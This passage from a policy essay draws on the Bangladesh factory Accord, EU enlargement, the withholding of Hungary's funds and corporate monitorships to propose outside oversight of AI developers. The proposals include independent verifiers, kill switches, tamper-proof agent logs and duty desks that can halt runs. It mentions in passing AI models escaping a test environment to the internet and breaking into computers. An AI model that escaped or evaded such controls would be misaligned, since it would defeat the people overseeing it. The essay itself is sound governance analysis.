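The unions could take a company that broke these promises to binding arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the result. They brought two cases, and both ended in settlements. In the second, a clothing company agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

Many factories missed their early deadlines, but by the time the first contract ended in 2018 they had completed about 85% of the repairs that the first inspections required, and by 2020 about 93%. These figures come from the Accord itself and count individual repairs. Far fewer factories had finished every item on their lists. Still, the engineers checked the work on site, and physical repairs such as fire doors are hard to fake.

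Factory owners and the government came to resent a foreign-run inspectorate. The High Court ordered the Accord's office to close by the end of November 2018. After appeals and negotiations, a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the office's inspectors and work on 1 June 2020. Manufacturers, who had no seats on the Accord's governing committee, share control of the council with the clothing companies and the unions.

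### Where the outsiders had control

Four well-known cases cannot show how often this kind of arrangement succeeds, but they help explain why some outsiders had more effect than others. Nearly all the outsiders had a narrow job, which made them easier to accept. That did not help Cumberland, who could give orders to Peruvian customs officers but could not make them obey.

The Bangladeshi engineers had no authority over anyone in the factories, but their findings determined which factories could get the foreign orders they needed. Those orders were a chokepoint, something that the local organisation cannot avoid and that somebody else controls. The Honduran stamps were another. The second signature in Liberia was a weaker chokepoint, since officials could try to route spending around it, as officials in Panama did.

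The two arrangements also differed in who could end them. In Guatemala, the man under investigation could. In Bangladesh, a court could close the Accord's office but could not cancel the contracts between European clothing companies and international unions, and those contracts gave the Accord leverage during the handover. Outsiders always need some local consent, but a designer can make sure that the person being checked cannot withdraw it alone.

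### Brussels and the missing national authorities

In the European Union, the missing institutions are often national regulators. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In November the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), in *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте*, cited a Politico count showing that 16 countries, including the six with no authority at all, had yet to make a final choice, which leaves 11 that had finished. Both counts show slow progress, though they measure slightly different things.

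For some AI systems the gap no longer matters, because the AI Office enforces the rules itself. According to Mondaq, the Office oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems built by the same company as the underlying model or by a company in the same group. ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's own models. In late 2025 the Commission proposed making this control exclusive, mainly so that one office would supervise a company's model and its products together. Exclusive control also spares countries without a regulator from supervising the largest companies.

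National authorities handle the rest of the enforcement. If a small Slovak company builds hiring software on someone else's model, enforcement falls to Slovakia, one of the six countries with no authority. Most of the rules for such high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, so the Slovak government has another year to create one. After that, enforcement will depend on what each country has set up, as 高 (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*.

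If a member state lacks the required authority, the European Commission can open a formal infringement procedure, which can end in court and fines against the state, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The Commission cannot simply take over the missing authority's job. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure.

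Some governments would like to hand over more of the work. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, is preparing a national authority but thinks a central European one would be best. Her preference is reasonable, since a country of 1.4 million people would struggle to hire enough specialists. But a government that expects Brussels to take over has less reason to set up its own authority quickly, and the AI Office is also short of staff.

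The transfer is much more secure than the arrangements in Guatemala or Ecuador. A member state that dislikes a decision by the AI Office can challenge it in court, but it cannot expel the officials, and changing the law takes a majority of governments and the European Parliament.

### California's verifiers

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on a much closer form of outside control. A state agency and national experts had until 16 November to say whether the law should make every large frontier developer:

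- host independent verification organisations on site, for regular audits and evaluations;
- have its safety framework, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- build a "kill switch" for its models, which a verifier would keep testing;
- report a wider range of incidents in which it loses control of a model.

The four outside experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman had been the first White House Chief Digital Officer, Nelson had run the White House science and technology office under President Biden, and Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later.

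The experts' proposal would have the state write minimum standards to replace the frameworks developers now write for themselves. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess each developer continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The verifiers would need sufficient access to the models, but press accounts do not mention a requirement for on-site offices. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke a verifier's licence. The experts also asked lawmakers to consider having officials assign verifiers to developers, as Gujarat does with factory auditors.

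Officials could also order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. CalMatters reports that the power is for cases where a company refuses to act.

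This plan leaves a gap in the middle of the four degrees. The verifiers would check, and in an emergency the state could take one decision out of the company's hands, but nobody would keep the log for a developer that couldn't keep its own. The plan relies on pressure instead. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to prove their compliance, and that a court could make proof a condition of developing further models. That would give the court powerful leverage, and would probably push a rich developer to hire the people it needed if they were available.

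None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants it in force quickly, notes that a law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. It could take effect sooner if lawmakers passed it with a two-thirds vote or in a special session. He expects companies to argue in court that the rules violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders or allow a shutdown without due process.

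### Corporate monitors

The closest precedent inside companies is the corporate monitor, usually a lawyer with a team of specialists. When a company settles a criminal case, American prosecutors sometimes require it to accept a monitor for two or three years. Judges can also appoint one. The monitor examines the company's controls, recommends changes and reports to the prosecutors or the court, all at the company's expense. The company normally has to adopt each recommendation or propose an equivalent, so a monitor has more power than an adviser but does not run the company.

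In 2012, HSBC paid $1.9 billion and was assigned a monitor over failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money. The monitor's large team spent about five years at the bank and criticised its slow progress. Prosecutors dropped the charges at the end of 2017. The public cannot judge whether the bank had done enough to justify that decision, because a federal appeals court ruled that it had no right to see the monitor's report.

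In 2013 a judge found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, and she appointed a monitor to review its antitrust training and policies. Apple objected to his fees, about $138,000 for the first two weeks, resisted his requests to interview executives and tried to have him removed, but an appeals court kept him in place. In 2015 the Justice Department agreed that the monitoring could end because Apple had improved its antitrust programme, though it complained that the company had never cooperated properly. A monitor with a court's backing can apparently get results from an unwilling company, but antitrust training is much easier to install than control over AI agents.

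There is little systematic evidence on whether corporate monitors work. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its settlements with companies worked. Comparing companies with and without monitors would be misleading, since prosecutors impose monitors on the companies with the worst controls. In 2025 the department ended several monitorships early and told prosecutors to use them more sparingly. Companies have noticed that the government may drop a monitorship before the monitor has finished.

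When a monitor is not enough, a court can appoint a receiver to take control. In 2006 a federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons, with power over staff, contracts and budgets, after finding that prisoners were dying needlessly because the system barely functioned. Care improved and the receiver gradually handed prisons back to the state, but the receivership was still running well over a decade later. The law under which California's attorney general is suing OpenAI also allows a judge to appoint a receiver. That would be an extreme remedy for an AI developer. Its researchers could resign and join a rival the same week, leaving the receiver, like Cumberland, in charge of an organisation that no longer followed orders.

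### Applying this to a developer

When the developer keeps no log, an outsider would do best to take over a few tasks that a third party can enforce. The cloud company that rents out the chips could have the same role as the New York bank that sold the Honduran stamps.

| Missing function | Outsider's role | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what agents do | Run it, on storage that the developer cannot alter | The cloud company rents chips for agents only if the recording is on |
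| Checking that a test has no internet connection | Co-sign | The cloud company starts the test only with both approvals |
| Halting a run at any hour | Run a duty desk | The desk can cut the power to the chips through the cloud company |
| Training staff to investigate alerts | Advise | None, so the developer has to want it |
| Deciding which models to build and sell | None, except a regulator's emergency power | A court order |

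A developer that owns its data centres could disable these controls more easily, and an inspector would have to check them on site.

The duty desk would need more people than its small task suggests. Covering one post day and night would take nearly five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,850. Covering six developers, with one post each, would take almost 30 people, all able to tell a dangerous run from a merely strange one. The outsider could need fewer people if it covered only nights and weekends, when the developer's own staff are least likely to be watching.

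It would be better to agree on an outsider's powers in advance than to negotiate them in a crisis. Arroyo and Maurer describe a 1921 contract in which El Salvador accepted a foreign agent who would oversee customs and could help run them only if the country defaulted. Lenders to large construction projects still use similar clauses, known as step-in rights. A regulator, investor or cloud company could write one for an AI developer. If the developer's staff missed too many staged incidents in two successive trials, an outside team would take over the log and the duty desk until the staff passed two trials in a row. The developer would otherwise keep control.

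### Legitimacy, liability and dependence

Foreign officials in a finance ministry are not accountable to the country's voters, so complaints about outside control can have merit even when they are self-serving. Panama's president called the American fiscal agent's office unconstitutional, although he had signed it into law himself, and Morales stressed Guatemala's sovereignty while the commission was investigating him.

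A company has a weaker claim to govern itself than a country does, especially when its models break into other people's computers. The more serious worry is that a government could misuse its control over a developer. The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic in 2026 for keeping limits on the use of its models, and officials stationed inside the company could have applied pressure much more quietly. The best protection is to limit what outsiders can do. If a duty desk can halt a run but cannot order changes to a model, an official who wants a safeguard removed can do little with it. California's proposed tests of evidence and court review would similarly guard against misuse of the power to order shutdowns.

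Liability is a harder problem. When a developer and an outsider share a job, each may assume the other is doing it. Anthropic's models reached the internet partly because neither the company nor its testing partner had properly checked the connection. After an accident, the developer could also blame the outsider. California's SB 813 already gives developers some help in court for commissioning an audit, and a developer would surely claim the same help for letting a verifier run its log.

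The law could keep the developer fully liable to victims whoever did the work, and let it recover money from an outsider who was negligent. Mistaken halts need a different rule. If a wrongly halted run costs the developer $2 million and the outsider earns $3 million a year from the contract, two honest mistakes would cost more than a year's fee, so an outsider liable for them would hesitate to halt any run. The contract should excuse halts made in good faith and penalise the outsider for failing to monitor.

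International development experts worry most that governments will come to depend on outside help, because officials don't learn a job they never do. An AI developer might similarly leave safety to an outside body and move its own engineers to products. Putting the developer's staff on the outside team from the first day would help, because they would learn the work by doing it. The outside body could also charge more than an in-house team would cost. If it charged $20 million a year for work the developer's own team could do for $10 million, managers would have a reason to hire that team.

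Perhaps some functions should never return to the developer. A developer racing its rivals will always be tempted to let a doubtful test continue, however skilled its staff become. For decisions like that, permanently requiring a second approval from an outside body may be worth the delay.

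## Making compliance last after the pressure ends

An outside team that keeps a developer's log will usually want to hand it over eventually, as the foreign engineers in Bangladesh handed over their factory inspections. The team's last task is to leave behind an institution that will keep meeting the condition on its own. The European Union's expansion into Eastern Europe is the strongest case for conditionality, and it also shows which changes last, because the EU's pressure dropped sharply on the day each country joined.

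### Why candidate countries changed their laws

In 2004 and 2007 the EU admitted twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist. Each first had to show that it was a working democracy and adopt the EU's existing laws, on subjects from food safety to competition. In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) concluded from case studies of many policy areas and candidate countries that the EU's influence varied with how credible its conditions were and how much a government stood to lose at home by adopting the rules.

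In a later paper, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) explain that a candidate must believe both that the EU will keep it out if it fails to meet the conditions and that the EU will let it in if it succeeds. It is hard to believe both, because a union that can easily do without a candidate may also turn away one that has done everything asked. A near entry date has a stronger effect than a distant one. What governments stood to lose at home mattered mainly for the democratic conditions, because a government that relies on courts it controls to stay in power loses if it makes them independent. For technical rules, clear EU requirements mattered more.

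One can write this account as an inequality. Let R be the value of membership, p the chance of entry if the government complies, q the chance if it does not, and C the cost of the reform at home. If the government values a reward 10% less for every year it has to wait, it complies when

(p − q) × R × 0.9^years > C

In the following examples, membership is worth 10 and the reform costs 4.

| Situation | p | q | Years to entry | Value of complying | Does it comply? |
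|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry is near and both beliefs hold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Entry is far away | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.8 | No |
| Some members may block it anyway | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.4 | No |
| The EU seems likely to admit it regardless | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.6 | No |

Turkey and Macedonia were in the third situation. In surveys between 2005 and 2010, more than half of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership, and Greece blocked talks with Macedonia over the country's name. Both countries' democratic ratings rose at first, then fell once it was clear that no reward was coming soon.

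### What lasted after entry

New members' compliance with the laws of the single market did not slip after they joined the EU. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected it to, because the EU cannot expel a member and has only penalties to use after entry. In *After conditionality*, Sedelmeier (2008) found that virtually all the new members had a better record on EU law than virtually all the old ones in the first four years after enlargement. The pattern still held in 2015, with Poland the main exception. Later studies did not find the new members worse than the old ones at applying EU directives, although some scholars had suspected them of passing laws without applying them. Countries that had built specialised offices for EU law before they joined complied better afterwards, even where the rest of the civil service was weak.

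This is encouraging, but the pressure had not really ended, because the European Commission can still bring infringement cases that end in fines, and it needs no other government's agreement to do so. The record suggests that a modest, dependable penalty can be enough to sustain compliance when a capable office already exists.

The EU has little law on how a state hires and promotes its officials, so in that area the pressure mostly stopped once a state joined. Meyer-Sahling (2009), in *Sustainability of Civil Service Reforms in Central and Eastern Europe*, examined the state of civil service reforms five years later. *Civil service professionalisation in the Western Balkans*, a later report that builds on the study, cites its finding that the candidates had made significant progress towards a professional civil service before entry, but that only the Baltic states kept investing in it afterwards.

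Sedelmeier (2012), in *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, studied the gender equality institutions that five new EU members had set up. Whether these lasted depended on what the governing parties wanted and on whether anyone else could block a change. An outside body cannot choose a country's next government or a company's next chief executive, but it can try to ensure that someone else has the power to block changes.

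### Hungary and the withheld money

Hungary joined the EU in 2004. Six years later Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to change the constitution, and his government began to concentrate power. The EU's gravest sanction, under Article 7 of its treaty, is to suspend a member's voting rights, but all the other governments must first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached EU values. The European Parliament started this procedure in 2018, and it was still open in October 2026. Ordinary lawsuits achieved more, though not full compliance. When Hungary forced judges into early retirement, a lawsuit by the EU led it to change the rule, but the government compensated the judges instead of reinstating them.

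In 2022 the EU turned to withholding money, which did not require unanimity. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | EU governments suspend about €6.3 billion over corruption, public purchasing and conflicts of interest |
| December 2023 | The Commission frees a separate €10.2 billion after Hungary reforms its courts |
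| April 2026 | Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeats Orbán and wins its own two-thirds majority |
| July 2026 | EU finance ministers approve a revised €10 billion recovery plan for Hungary |
| 23 September 2026 | The Commission judges the anti-corruption reforms sufficient, two weeks after Hungary reports them complete |
| 13 October 2026 | EU governments lift the 2022 suspension |
| 20 November 2026 | The Commission finds that Hungary has met 126 of the 127 conditions for the recovery money |

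By October, only €4.2 billion of the suspended money could still be recovered. Orbán's government had let about a third of the money lapse or go elsewhere rather than meet all the conditions. Under pressure, it created an Integrity Authority to look for misuse of EU funds, but Magyar's government later had to expand the authority's powers.

Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that the new government says it amended more than 100 pieces of legislation within months. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) quotes Magyar as saying that "just a few weeks were enough" to reach a deal that had previously stalled. By the test for telling unwillingness from incapacity, Hungary had been unwilling, because the gap closed as soon as its leaders wanted to close it.

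It is harder to say whether the frozen money helped to change who governed Hungary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026), Magyar campaigned partly on closer ties with the EU, and the economy had stagnated for years. The freeze probably helped him on both counts. But voters had other reasons to tire of a government after 16 years, and we can't know how they would have voted without the freeze.

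It is too early to know whether the reforms will last. Magyar's majority passed them in months, and a later majority of the same size could repeal them just as quickly. Hungary's decision to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do, should be harder to reverse. The Office's prosecutors investigate fraud against the EU budget and do not answer to national ministers, and the EU treaties have no procedure for leaving it.

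The EU's leverage is also about to shrink. The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* notes that Hungary's request for the recovery money is its first and last. Once the Commission pays, it can no longer use that money to secure compliance, though about €2.2 billion stays blocked over academic freedom, and the EU can suspend future funds. The unmet condition was an interim report on how well some tax rules work. If Hungary does not satisfy the Commission on it, the Commission will cut the payment in proportion, so it avoids the IMF's awkward choice between stopping a loan and waiving the breach.

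### Conditions that weaken the people who carry them out

Hungarian officials could do the work once ministers let them, but some conditions leave officials less able to do it. In *The World System and the Hollowing Out of State Capacity*, Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2019) studied 141 developing countries from 1985 to 2014, grouping the years into three-year periods. They measured the quality of each country's bureaucracy with a rating from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They then counted binding IMF stabilisation conditions, which set targets for totals such as debt or the budget deficit, and binding structural conditions, which require particular reforms, such as selling a state company or cutting public jobs.

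IMF programmes as a whole had no significant effect on the rating, but among countries with programmes, each extra structural condition lowered it by 1.24 points on average in the next period. A country's rating depends heavily on its previous one, so the losses build up. A country with about three more structural conditions than usual would lose 4 points at first and about 18 in the long run if the heavier load continued. Stabilisation conditions had no significant effect.

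Reinsberg and colleagues think the difference depends on how much choice a government keeps. A debt limit lets ministers decide what to cut, and they tend to spare the officials they need. An order to shrink the civil service removes that choice, and skilled people leave when pay and job security fall. Companies about to lose protection also press officials for exceptions. In a smaller set of 43 countries, each additional structural condition was associated with a 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of firms reporting bribery.

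A weak bureaucracy may lead to a crisis, the crisis to a loan, and the loan to a long list of conditions, so the conditions would look harmful even if they did nothing. Reinsberg and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first modelled which countries enter programmes, using facts such as how often a country votes with the big Western powers at the United Nations. They then estimated the effect of conditions using variation that had nothing to do with a country's own officials. When many countries borrow at once, the Fund's money is tighter and it tends to demand more, especially from the countries that usually get long lists, and they used that extra demand for the estimate.

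This answer is serious but incomplete. Many countries borrow at once during a world economic crisis, and the crisis itself might damage the civil services of the usual heavy borrowers for reasons unrelated to the Fund. The main result is also fairly fragile, reaching the usual 5% significance level in only one of five versions. The researchers acknowledge that the rating is subjective. In 2009, five years before their data end, the Fund also abolished one of the two kinds of binding structural condition they counted, so the result partly reflects a practice it has given up.

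Privatisation and cuts to public employment did much of the harm, and both are meant to shrink the state. A condition that makes an AI developer hire an incident team expands the organisation instead. The most relevant finding for a developer is that targets did less damage than prescribed reforms. The study also found no significant effect from the total number of conditions, but that test was statistically weak, so a small organisation could still have too many conditions to cope with.

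### What a developer needs inside

To keep meeting a condition without outside pressure, a developer needs at least an internal audit function, a named official who can stop a release, incident records, and a safe way for staff to report problems.

Banks and listed companies normally have an internal audit department, which checks whether the rest of the organisation controls its risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a frontier developer might build one. The department's head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, which approves the audit plan for the coming year. If the head of audit reported to the chief executive instead, managers could keep awkward subjects off the plan.

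Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels.

| Level | What the auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound, and whether safeguards block harmful requests | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, how warnings reach the top, what the board sees | Slowest | Low |

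The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 were mostly at the system and governance levels, so a developer with little money for audit should probably audit those levels first. Governance is the cheapest to audit, but the developer should not stop there. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it left a known software flaw unpatched, and attackers used it.

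A developer can staff its internal audit function itself, hire an outside firm to run it, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and can keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows the technology less well and may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the chief audit executive inside and bringing in specialists for particular jobs. They point to the British online bank Monzo, which began in 2018 with a fully outsourced function, moved to a shared one, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. This approach would suit a developer starting from nothing, though AI can change a great deal in the six years Monzo took.

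The usual yearly audit is slow for this industry too. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major models, so a developer could release three between audits. They suggest adding reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident, and automatic checks of things like logging.

They acknowledge limits to their proposal. Someone who moves from the safety team to internal audit should wait before auditing controls they helped design, but few people outside that team understand the controls. Auditors can judge whether a control is well designed from policies and procedures alone, but to find out whether it works, they need interviews, incident records, and sometimes access to the systems themselves. The proposal also draws on other industries, not on the experience of a frontier developer that has tried it.

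Other industries also give reasons for caution. Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department throughout its unauthorised accounts scandal. In January 2025 an American bank regulator fined the bank's former chief auditor $7 million for his part in that failure. The same personal risk would give a chief auditor at an AI company a strong reason to stand firm.

The official who can stop a release could work like the "qualified person" in EU medicine, who must certify every batch made in the EU before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer's licence names that person, who must meet legal requirements on training and experience and can face disciplinary action for certifying badly. An AI developer's equivalent would need a fixed term, a written decision for each release, and a rule that only the board can overrule the decision, with notice to the regulator. A new AI model is much harder to judge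 than a batch of tablets, so the official would often be deciding under uncertainty, which is a reason to protect them from dismissal for being too cautious.

Incident records should belong to someone outside the team that runs the tests, and should include near misses. Internal auditors can then sample them, as an outside auditor would.

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report confidentially to an outside body, NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional mistakes that they report promptly. After the dismissals at OpenAI, AI researchers might trust a channel outside the company more than one inside it.

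A board can abolish any of these four at a single meeting. A regulator could give someone the power to object, as in Sedelmeier's cases, by writing into a settlement or licence that the company needs the regulator's consent to dismiss the chief auditor or the release official. The regulator should also deal with those people directly. Richter and Wunsch argue in *How EU conditionality entrenches state capture in the Western Balkans* that the EU has unintentionally strengthened bad government there and should deal with more than the ruling executive. A regulator that meets only the chief executive's policy staff may similarly give them control over the company's safety work.

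### When reporting crowds out the work

Each of these four things takes skilled people, and answering outside bodies' questions can take up those same people's time. Suppose six outside bodies each want four reports a year, and each report takes 15 working days to write. Those 360 days of work would take up about 20% of the time of a safety team of eight people who each work 220 days a year. For a team of three, they would take up about 55%, so the burden is heaviest at the developer with the least capacity. If the six bodies agreed to accept one common report each quarter, and it took 20 days to write, the small team would spend only about 12% of its time on reports.

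Gomez and colleagues raise the same concern about work inside the company, where more frequent audits mean more interviews and document requests for safety engineers. They suggest that systems collect evidence automatically, so that auditors can use the same logs that help staff catch a runaway model. The most useful conditions for a developer with weak institutions may be those it can show it has met using records its safety work already produces.

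Foreign donors once weakened ministries by setting up separate offices to run their projects, often staffed with officials hired away from those ministries at higher pay. In 2005 donors and governments agreed to cut the number of these offices by two thirds. An outside team that hires a developer's best safety engineers to keep its log would weaken the developer in the same way.

### When to ease supervision, and when to bring it back

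A regulator could compare the developer's record with signs like these.

| What to look at | Ready for lighter supervision | Slipping back |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds incidents | The developer's own staff, including most staged ones | Victims, journalists or outside testers |
| Power to stop a release | The official has delayed a release at real cost and kept the job | Managers have got round the official, or the post is empty |
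| Internal audit | The board has acted on a finding that managers disputed | The chief auditor now reports to an executive, or repairs miss their deadlines |
| Staff reports | People use the channel and stay at the company | Reports fall while testing grows, or people who report leave |
| Money | The safety budget survived a bad quarter | Safety staff move to product work and nobody replaces them |
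| Exceptions | Few, with written reasons | More every quarter, like the nurses' "exempt days" in Rajasthan |

Some of these signs can mislead. Reported incidents may fall because the models behave better or because staff have stopped looking for them. Staged incidents help to tell which. If staff still catch as many staged incidents as before, the models are probably behaving better.

The regulator should not decide too early. A developer with a 25% chance of failing each quarterly trial has a 32% chance of passing four in a row and a 10% chance of passing eight. Two years of good results are therefore much better evidence than one, though a frontier developer may change a great deal in that time.

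Good results under supervision don't show how a developer will behave without it. Eastern European governments kept reforming their civil services until they joined the European Union. A regulator could test how a developer behaves unsupervised by withdrawing the outside team for three months, then sending it back to examine the records from that period. The test works only if the developer can't alter the records and doesn't know which weeks the team will examine.

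If the developer passes, the outsiders can leave in steps. They might first stop approving each repair, then stop reading the log every day, but keep a few surprise checks permanently. These checks cost little, and the EU's experience with market law suggests that even a small penalty does a lot to keep a capable office working if people expect to face it.

Hungary's slide began with a change of government after it had joined the EU. A regulator should therefore return to closer supervision for a while after a new chief executive arrives, another company buys the developer, or many safety staff leave at once. The regulator can withdraw lighter supervision, whereas the EU could not withdraw membership. It should publish the triggers in advance, for example two failed trials in a row or a release over the official's objection. Otherwise, restoring supervision will look like an accusation, and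 the regulator will put it off.
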